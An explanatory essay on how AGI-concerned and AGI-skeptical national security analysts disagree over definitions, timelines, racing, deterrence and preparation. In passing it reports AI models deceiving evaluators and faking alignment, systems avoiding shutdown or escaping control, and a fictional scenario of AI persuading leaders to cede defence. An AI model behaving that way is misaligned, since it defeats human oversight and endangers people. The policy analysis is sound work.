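# The disagreements that divide AGI-concerned and AGI-skeptical national security analysts

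## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. National security analysts disagree about how seriously governments should take it. AGI-concerned analysts think it could plausibly arrive within about ten years and that governments should act now. AGI-skeptical analysts doubt that AGI is near, that it would greatly affect the balance of power between states, or that governments should build policy around it. Other analysts don't predict a date and plan for several possible futures.

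The U.S. Congress has already legislated on AGI without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a provision of the yearly defence authorisation act, defines terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. It gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to create a steering committee of senior officials and officers. The committee must write policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report by January 31, 2027.

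### Competing definitions

Most security writers' definitions of AGI start from the range of things a system can do. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, describe AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". They call the point at which a system would qualify "potentially unknowable". Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but their editors find that most describe a system that does valuable or important tasks at least as well as a human, over a general range, with a degree of autonomy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more concrete in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describing "drop-in virtual workers" that can do at expert level anything a person does in front of a computer. Their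 report came out of a March 2025 workshop held by a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition has two conditions. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must work without a person directing every step.

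Speakers at a September 2025 roundtable in the US Capitol preferred to define AGI by what it would make possible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). One described general cognitive labour on demand, with "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments and militaries in a lasting fog of war. A third used the term only for a system that can "automate the process of automation", meaning one that substantially speeds up AI research itself.

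These definitions describe different systems. Software that handles most office work competently might meet OpenAI's bar yet contribute little to AI research, while a brilliant automated researcher that cannot run a payroll department would contribute a lot to AI research without meeting that bar. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, sets an even higher bar and treats AGI and superintelligence as one thing, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in every relevant domain. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, understandably complains that definitions are "all over the map".

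The choice of definition matters because one side can say AGI has arrived and the other can deny it without either being wrong about the facts. For example, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that declaring AGI before defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions anyway.

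Both camps could cite test scores. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but 62.7 percent under the test's standard conditions, which delete the model's record of its own reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that, according to the foundation that runs the test, even saturating it would not prove AGI, because its puzzles are closed and the real world is open-ended. On AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, Astra scored 41.4 percent. Someone who reads OpenAI's charter strictly can cite the AutomationBench score to argue that Astra is not AGI, while someone who cares about how efficiently a machine picks up new skills can cite the games to argue that it is. A defence planner may care more that OpenAI rated Astra as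 its first model able to find unknown software flaws and exploit them in well-defended systems largely by itself, a rating that holds under either definition.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest a gap as wide as that between an insect and an adult human. They also expect human-level AI to be a brief stage, because anyone with one expert-level system can run many copies in parallel, around the clock and at higher speed.

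The term "super intelligence" now has a second, official use in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal staff are to write "super intelligence" instead in their correspondence and non-statutory documents (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The Defense One reporter Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the new label was already "an existing term of art". The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses both senses, with "SI" meaning the ordinary AI that armies use today and "superintelligence", a few paragraphs later, meaning a machine a thousand times smarter than people.

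### Scaling, automated research, diffusion and loss of control

Four ideas recur in almost every argument about AGI and security. One is compute scaling, the regular gain in AI performance that has come with more computing power ("compute"), more data and larger models. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Because larger training runs have brought fairly predictable gains, forecasting is tempting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that if the trends of the past decade continue, AI will likely reach human level across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. But the trends may not continue, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe a plateau in which returns to scaling fall steeply,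 new methods are slow to appear, and AI beats people at many tasks but still lacks a few skills it would need to match them at everything.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AI to first take over tasks that occupy a human engineer for an hour, then tasks of a day or more, then the whole job of a top researcher. If each generation of systems helps to build the next, progress could accelerate. The first developer to automate research, if it had enough compute, might then gain decades' worth of progress in a few months. Analysts dispute this conjecture, partly because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take chips and time.

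Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first makers into general use across an economy, a military or a government, and it tends to lag well behind invention. Factories and firms took a long time to rebuild their processes around electricity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use this comparison to argue that even if AI had stopped improving in 2026, the world would keep changing for years as people put existing systems to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more skeptical lesson from slow diffusion. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they argue that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than arrive in sudden breakthroughs, so AGI is neither a clear nor an actionable threshold. Participants in the Capitol roundtable observed that American firms often stress frontier breakthroughs, whereas China's "AI Plus" strategy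 puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it. The worry arises because developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully explain why a trained model acts as it does. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, researchers have already caught current models deceiving their evaluators and pretending to share their trainers' aims, and leading experts say they do not yet know how to control AGI or superintelligence. Roundtable speakers in Washington worried about systems that deceive people or avoid shutdown because doing so helps them reach a goal. People could also lose control gradually, without AI systems resisting them, if competitive pressure leads companies and governments to hand over one decision after another to software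 until people have little influence on economic or political life. Writers on AI risk call this gradual disempowerment.

### Who the analysts are

Think-tank researchers write much of the literature. RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, and its staff run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers and must recommend what the government should do. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a company could, at the touch of a button, produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

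Former officials are prominent on all sides. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, wrote with Mitre in 2025 that the United States and China are running five different AI races. Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, helped edit the Kreps and Brundage volume for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. Cass-Beggs used to head strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

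Military scholars write in the journals of staff colleges and service universities. International relations academics such as Sarah Kreps of Cornell, James Fearon of Stanford and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech bring theories of war and deterrence that long predate the current AI boom. A few AI specialists, among them Bengio and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, write for the same audience. Some of the misunderstandings in the debate arise because an AI researcher who has watched models improve every few months and a historian of military innovation who has studied armies that took decades to change are generalising from very different cases.

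### Three questions that people merge

National security analysts who argue about AGI are often arguing about three separate questions: whether it will come soon, whether it would transform the balance of power between states, and what governments should do now. The positions below show that expecting AGI soon does not commit an analyst to a particular view on the other two.

| Analyst | Will AGI come soon? | Would it transform power between states? | What should governments do now? |
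|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Yes; AI will be able to do most valuable computer-based work by 2027 | The race itself makes catastrophic accidents, misuse and war likelier | Agree on baseline safety standards and verify them |
| Kreps | Her argument needs no date | The main danger is the murky period before AGI | Consider that a faster, more open race may be safer |
| Fearon | Grants AGI for the sake of argument | It would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability | Worry most about small groups with weapons of mass destruction |
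| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Uncertain; a 5 percent chance in five years is enough to act on | Possibly, through war between AI powers or domination by one | Prepare now, and prevent AGI until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They reject AGI as a milestone | Effects will follow slow diffusion | Do not organise policy around a threshold |

Brundage and Kreps both think the race toward AGI deserves strategists' attention, but they disagree about whether speed makes it more dangerous. One could accept both Brundage's date and Fearon's view of deterrence, and conclude that a government should fund the detection of engineered pathogens before it spends anything to guard against a disarming strike. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give some of the most drastic advice in the table without claiming that AGI is likely. A skeptic can doubt that there is a threshold and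 still expect very large effects, provided they come slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

### What makes a disagreement a crux

A disagreement is a crux if settling it would change what at least one side recommends.

The timing of AGI is often a crux, though not between every pair of analysts. A contributor to Lawfare argues that even a delay in the arrival of superintelligence "changes the policy prescription", and that 2037 would still be much earlier than surveyed AI researchers expect on average. An analyst who wants an emergency programme because AGI is due next year would have to withdraw the proposal if AGI turned out to be due in 2045. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota hold that a 5 percent chance within five years already makes it irresponsible for governments to have no plans, so evidence that cut the odds from 50 percent to 10 would not change their advice to prepare. A skeptic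 who wants to change their minds has to argue that small odds of an enormous harm do not justify the cost of preparing.

The dispute over whether Astra is AGI mostly does not affect policy. If Huang and Marcus agreed on a definition tomorrow, the model could still break into the same computer systems, and a sensible cyber defence budget would not change. The definition matters only when a policy depends on it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, propose preventing the development of AGI, "appropriately defined", until a legitimate process has judged the risk. Under that rule, the definition would determine which companies must stop. The Federation of American Scientists accordingly proposes that planners use operational thresholds, such as the ability to automate research or to work alone over long periods, instead of academic benchmarks.

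Differences in tone are even less central to the dispute. Lindsay writes that the "white hot" excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, and the Lawfare contributor likens the mood to Cold War red scares. Both may be right about the mood, but an analyst could agree with them and still want the Pentagon to write a contingency plan.

Attitudes to the AI industry can affect how analysts judge the evidence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves warn that companies have incentives to exaggerate their progress. RAND lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, among the donors to its AGI initiative, though it says that donors have no influence over findings. Such distrust is a crux when a recommendation relies on a company's claims. If a forecast also draws on prediction markets and independent experts, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota say theirs does, the skeptic has to dispute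 those sources too.

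## The case for taking AGI seriously now

An analyst can be concerned about AGI without trusting anyone's forecast. Jim Mitre held several senior posts at the Pentagon and helped set up its Chief Digital and AI Office before he moved to RAND. When a RAND interviewer asked him for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He still favours thinking the matter through beforehand, because the people building the most advanced models say a far more capable system may be close, they may be right, and the stakes are high.

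Mitre made the same case to the Senate in March 2025, testifying that the emergence of AGI "is plausible, and the consequences so profound" that the national security community should plan for it. He and his co-author Joel Predd, an engineer, didn't try to guess whether it would come in a few years, in a few decades or never, so a slow year for AI does little to refute their argument. But Mitre never puts a number on "plausible". Someone who gives AGI a 2 percent chance within ten years and someone who gives it 50 percent could both agree with him, though they would presumably spend very different sums on the problem.

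### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Mitre and Predd sorted the possible consequences of AGI into five "hard national security problems", a list Mitre later presented to the Senate.

The first concern is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which a state exploits so many flaws in a rival's defences that the rival can't retaliate online. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a "splendid first strike" leaves the enemy unable to hit back. Mitre's thought experiment about a million top programmers helps to show how this could happen. Finding exploitable flaws in software takes skill and time, and every state has a limited number of people who can do it. A company with such a workforce would remove that limit almost overnight. Washington might learn of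 it from a press release, since private companies rather than the government are developing the technology. Mitre claims only that this could seriously disrupt the balance between cyber attack and cyber defence. The same programmers could also repair a country's own systems, so the result would depend partly on whether attackers or defenders put them to work faster.

AGI could also alter national power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it. Mitre calls this a systemic shift, and cites Michael Horowitz's work on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it. Widespread use of AGI might change whether it is easier to hide or to find, which would matter a great deal to a country that relies on submarines staying hidden. It might also change whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether commanders should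 centralise decisions or push them down the ranks. Skeptics cite the same history to argue that AGI would matter less than its enthusiasts think. But that history can also be a reason to start early, because a military that needs decades to reorganise would start too late if it waited until the technology was on sale.

The third problem is "empowered nonexperts." Mitre worries that AGI could serve as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step and in context, how to make a dangerous weapon such as virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he worries that advances in related fields are making the practical work easier too, and that AI agents may carry out some of it for the attacker.

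The fourth problem is that AGI might itself become an actor in world affairs. A system with advanced programming skills might "break out of the box", operate across computer networks and make far-reaching decisions beyond human control. It could resist being switched off without being malicious. Defence planners usually rely on the threat of punishment, and it isn't clear what punishment they could threaten software with.

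The fifth problem, instability, could arise even if AGI is never built. Mitre argues that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. If officials in Beijing think Washington is a year away from a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that rivals can neither resist nor close in time, they have a reason to act within the year, even if the American project is making no progress. Mitre compares this to the Cold War fear that one side would misread the other and strike first. An AGI-skeptical analyst who is certain the technology is decades off still has to care whether other governments share that certainty.

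Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. He gave RAND's interviewer two examples. A crash programme to build AGI makes "perfect sense" if the only goal is for the United States to lead, but it might spur China to race and so add to instability. A moratorium would deal with the problem of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the pause to get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

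### The argument in premises

Most AGI-concerned analysts share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Governments should prepare for an event that is plausible and would do great harm, if preparing costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
2. AGI could plausibly arrive within about ten years. (Disputed)
3. Its arrival would sharply shift power between states, or put dangerous abilities in the hands of people or machines that no government controls. (Disputed)
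4. Once AGI had visibly arrived, governments would not have enough time to prepare. (Disputed)
5. Governments can take steps now that would help, and that cost little compared with the harm. (Disputed)
6. So governments should start preparing now.

Few people in national security would reject premise 1, since governments already stockpile vaccines and rehearse for nuclear accidents on the same reasoning. A skeptic who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one of premises 2 to 5.

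Premise 2 is harder to deny than it looks, since even small odds may be worth planning for. To deny premise 3, the skeptic needs an answer to each of the five problems. For example, the point that armies adopt new technology slowly is a good reply to the worry about systemic shifts, but a malicious mentor could do harm without any army reorganising.

Premise 4 gets less attention than it deserves. If AGI spread slowly, governments could see it coming and adjust, and the case for acting now would be much weaker. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upended an American president's plans. These cases show that governments get surprised, but they don't show that AGI would arrive as a surprise, and most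 new technologies haven't.

Premise 5 is probably the best one for a skeptic to challenge, because "steps" could mean anything from a few briefings to a national crash programme. The cost depends on the remedy, and the concerned analysts disagree about which remedy to choose. Some want to win a race, some want to deter one, some want to prepare the government for any outcome, and some want to slow everyone down.

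### Racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Unlike Mitre, he gave dates. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he extrapolated trends in computing power, spending, algorithms and energy use to predict AGI by about 2027, meaning AI that could fully automate remote jobs. He expected those systems to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman ones would follow about a year later. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, which is a good reason to check his reasoning closely.

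Aschenbrenner's main example in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 tanks against more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth and better tank sights. He argues that billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

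He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. He adds that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it first appears because the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training with them, whereas a country two years ahead in AI research would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would speed up production and that some capabilities, such as hacking, need little hardware. He also admits that "we don't know the limits of science" or the frictions that could slow things down.

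He thinks China could rival the United States in the race to AGI by outbuilding it and stealing its algorithms. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He considered security at American laboratories so poor that stealing their algorithms would be trivial. He sees securing the laboratories as the most urgent task, because the theft of a finished model would wipe out the American lead at once.

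Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. He expects the period around superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, and thinks developers may need to stop for six months to ensure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. Once America was clearly going to win, it could offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on dangerous uses. The plan depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety, and on rivals not trying to stop it as they fall behind.

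The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's orders a "DX" rating, its highest priority, so that suppliers would fill them first. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

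Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and shouldn't count on its intelligence agencies for warning. This argument applies premise 4 to a rival. Because it rests on what Washington might not know, it would justify a crash programme whether or not China had one. Asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged risks along the way, but his answer addressed who should have AGI, not whether anyone could control it.

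In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Dubach identifies three assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's proposal that the government take over the leading AI laboratories: AI capabilities will grow rapidly, the military stakes are decisive, and AI will stay controllable. Dubach thinks research on deceptive AI behaviour weakens the third assumption. He also checked the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where looser export controls and commercial deals differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

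The military theorist Ben Zweibelson restated the case for readers in the armed services in February 2026. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* he argues that AGI will probably emerge within a decade, and that the "Free World" must both win the race and avert the existential dangers that would remain for any winner. He divides opinion into "boomers", who expect AI to remain a tool, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who hope to manage it carefully. He opens with a fictional scenario in which America gets AGI first, in 2026. By 2030 the American system has persuaded its leaders to hand over control of national defence, the Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy nearly all advanced technology on Earth. The scenario isn't evidence, but it fits awkwardly with his call to win the race, because the side that gets AGI first also loses everything.

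### Deterring

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but reject his remedy. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They worry about a rival state gaining dominance, rogue actors acquiring AI that can hack computers or engineer viruses, and humans losing control of AI. These concerns closely match problems on RAND's list.

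*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that if a state tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals will expect it to gain a decisive advantage and fear for their survival. They will therefore try to wreck the project first, beginning with covert sabotage and moving, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the attempt. The paper therefore rejects a bid for monopoly. It also rejects a hands-off policy and a moratorium.

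Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the MAIM proposal as a chain of claims, partly to find out which ones need the most support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes MAIM from racing. Racers also want to slow their adversaries down, but mutual deterrence slows both sides. Analysts separately dispute whether sabotage would deter anyone, since missile strikes might be the only credible threat against well-defended projects.

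Aschenbrenner predicts much the same behaviour as Hendrycks and colleagues. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as superintelligence approaches, including attempts to disable a rival's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. He concludes that America needs a lead long enough to get through this period safely, while Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no country should seek one. An analyst who believes that rivals would attack has a strong reason to prefer the second conclusion, because a longer American lead makes an attack more tempting to the side that is losing.

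### Preparing

RAND's researchers mostly decline to pick a winner or a strategy for winning. Mitre asks the government to do three things. Officials should understand the current state of the technology, which is hard when private firms are building it. They should look for military uses by giving the best models to the people who would use them, with enough computing power and the right networks to run real experiments. For example, cyber operators could test what a frontier coding model adds to attack and defence. Officials should also have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough, which RAND's crisis exercises are meant to help with.

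An official who thought AGI was fifty years away might still agree to the first two, since current models already write software well. The main attraction of preparing is that it requires much less agreement about the future than racing or deterrence does.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, extends the approach to competition with China and argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national strategy. He describes AGI and superintelligence as potential systems and doesn't assume that they will arrive. In his view, a country competes partly through its ability to absorb shocks, so safety measures needn't put it at a disadvantage.

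Preparation has its limits, though. Mitre warns against optimising for any one of the five problems, but he doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict. A government that knows the technology well and has contingency plans would still have to decide whether to approve a Manhattan-style programme if one came to a vote in Congress next spring.

### Slowing down

Some concerned analysts oppose a race to superintelligence and think governments should try to slow the technology itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. They argue that if this is true, a race would make war between great powers more likely, because no state could safely let its rival finish. It would also raise the risk of losing control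 of the systems and would undermine liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner can't escape this argument by insisting that superintelligence is as powerful as he says, because the more powerful it is, the more the side that is behind has to fear from the race.

Others want to stop for reasons that have little to do with rival states. Zweibelson quotes the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote in 2025 that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. If they are right, it makes no difference whether America or China builds it first. Very few national security analysts go this far, and one can favour slowing down while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

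Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control worked because it left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained little. With AGI, he argues, a lead of a few months might bring total dominance, so cheating would be worth almost any risk. But a government that cheated would still risk losing control of the AGI it built, and perhaps being attacked before it finished. If each government would race no matter what the other did, no treaty would last. If each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, the main difficulty is verification, because inspectors would have to find a hidden project within the few months that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

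## The case against building policy around AGI

Racing, deterring, preparing and slowing down all treat AGI as an event that governments should plan for. Skeptical analysts object for several independent reasons that are easy to confuse. Some doubt that AGI is near. Some doubt that it would be decisive, because success in war and government takes more than intelligence. Others think that pursuing AGI does harm whether or not it is near, because the pursuit diverts money and attention from putting existing AI to use.

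The skeptical argument runs roughly as follows. Each premise answers the premise with the same number in the concerned analysts' argument.

1. Governments should prepare for an unlikely event only if preparing costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
2. AGI is unlikely to arrive within about ten years. (Disputed)
3. Even if it arrived, it would shift power between states slowly, because people and institutions would have to learn to use it. (Disputed)
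4. Governments would therefore see the effects coming and have time to adjust. (Disputed)
5. Policies built around AGI cost a lot, partly because they crowd out the adoption of existing AI. (Disputed)
6. So governments should not build policy around AGI.

A skeptic doesn't need all of these premises. If premises 3 and 4 are true, it matters much less whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048. Even a small chance that AGI arrives soon can justify cheap precautions, so someone who doubts only the date also needs premise 5. Premise 3 doesn't apply to the malicious mentor or the rogue system on RAND's list.

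### AI as a normal technology

Premises 3 and 4 draw on a general argument about technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They count both as "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI will have small effects. They object that optimists and pessimists alike treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

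Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes progress in AI methods from progress in applications and in adoption. Methods are what researchers produce, such as a more capable model. Applications are products that use these methods. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use those products.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads satellite images better than any human analyst. An intelligence agency would still need software to run the model on classified networks, and would have to test it there. It would then have to decide how far to trust the results, retrain its staff and change who signs off on a report. The laboratory might finish its part in months, while the agency might take ten years.

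Most definitions of AGI describe a milestone in methods. This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, in a follow-up the next month, called it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone for transformative AI (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If they are right, the day a laboratory announces AGI would be a poor date to plan around, and governments would have years to watch its effects spread.

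The argument works best for large organisations with a lot to rearrange. A criminal gang trying to hack a hospital has no classified network to certify and no staff to retrain. Concerned analysts can also reply that, unlike electricity, AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself by writing the software, running the tests and training the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with past technologies can't settle that, since none of those technologies could do much of the work of their own adoption.

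### Obstacles on the way

Trent Kannegieter, who worked in the machine-learning industry, argued in Lawfare that the policy prescription would change if AGI took longer to arrive. His *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner two months after *Situational Awareness* appeared. Kannegieter argued that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on four leaps of faith: that OpenAI's GPT-4 was about as smart as a bright high-school student, that models can reason, that developers won't run short of data, and that they will stop models from making things up. He didn't claim that any of these problems was insoluble, only that solving them would take new tools and more time.

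Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates from a comparison between models and students. He placed GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at the level of a high-schooler, and argued that a similar increase in computing would lead to models at the level of expert researchers and beyond. Kannegieter replied that models and people are good and bad at different things. A model of that time could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but it might also invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue as a thickener for pizza sauce. If models and people differ in this way, the student comparison doesn't necessarily show that more computing will produce expert researchers.

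This criticism has held up better than his evidence that models couldn't reason. He chose tests whose answers a model was unlikely to have seen in training. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles and the predecessor of the games on which Astra later did so well. In July 2024 the best model scored 43 percent on it, against a human average of 84. GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic never exceeded 10 percent once the numbers reached five digits. Models could write snippets of code but failed when asked to make a simple adjustment. A model that learned "A is B" in training often couldn't work out that B is A.

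Later results have made most of these examples out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reported a verified score of 97.5 percent for that model on the first generation of ARC puzzles. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. That is the company's own count, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't adjust a few lines of code. A model that can write and run a program can also use one to do long multiplication. Kannegieter had cited ARC to rebut Aschenbrenner's remark that researchers were "running out of benchmarks", but Aschenbrenner turned out to be closer to right.

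Kannegieter also doubted that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to break a problem into intermediate steps, would enable reasoning. He pointed out that the model would still have to choose the right steps and get each one right. Developers have since trained models to work through long chains of steps, which led to much of the progress on puzzles and mathematics.

His other two obstacles are harder to dismiss. Analysts he cited gave 2028 as the median date by which developers could run out of high-quality public training data, and copyright lawsuits might deprive them of some of it sooner. Computer-generated data might fill the gap, but developers would need to know what the real world looks like to generate data that represents it. He also worried about knowledge that nobody has written down, which matters a great deal to a forecast that relies on machines taking over AI research.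 A good AI researcher may be unable to explain why one experiment looks more promising than another, just as a master chef may be unable to explain how he cooks.

He made a related point about AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go and that Aschenbrenner had treated as a model for training general intelligence. Go has a clear winner, so a program can learn from the result of every game, but most tasks have no such signal. Progress since then fits his point, as models have improved especially fast at mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer.

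Kannegieter thought hallucinations would be fatal to an automated researcher because each step of its work would build on the last. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would finish a hundred-step project without an error only about 37 percent of the time. An agent that checks its own work would do much better, though how much better depends on how well it catches its mistakes.

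He cared about dates because of what governments might do in a panic. If AGI is three years away, officials could justify nationalising the laboratories, restricting foreign researchers or banning some large models. If it is 13 years away, those measures look rash, and they could stifle the research that would make AI safer. He supported the longer estimate with a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance that complex knowledge work such as their own would be automated by 2060. The survey predates the models of the past two years, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

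Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology for a general audience, argues for doubt without relying on test scores. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) responds to several Anthropic employees who had said publicly the day before that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He replies that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the companies' claim that their models will find the missing ideas by themselves a warmed-over trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

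No benchmark score can refute this argument, but the argument is little help to a planner estimating timing, because nobody can predict how long it will take to find ideas that haven't been identified. Newport's argument is also about superintelligence, so someone could accept it completely and still worry about Mitre's million programmers, who need only be as good as the best humans.

### War and human judgement

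Lindsay is even more dismissive of the forecasts, putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". But his estimate is for a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is a much stricter test than most definitions set. His argument about war is more useful to a planner because it would still apply if AGI by a looser definition arrived next year.

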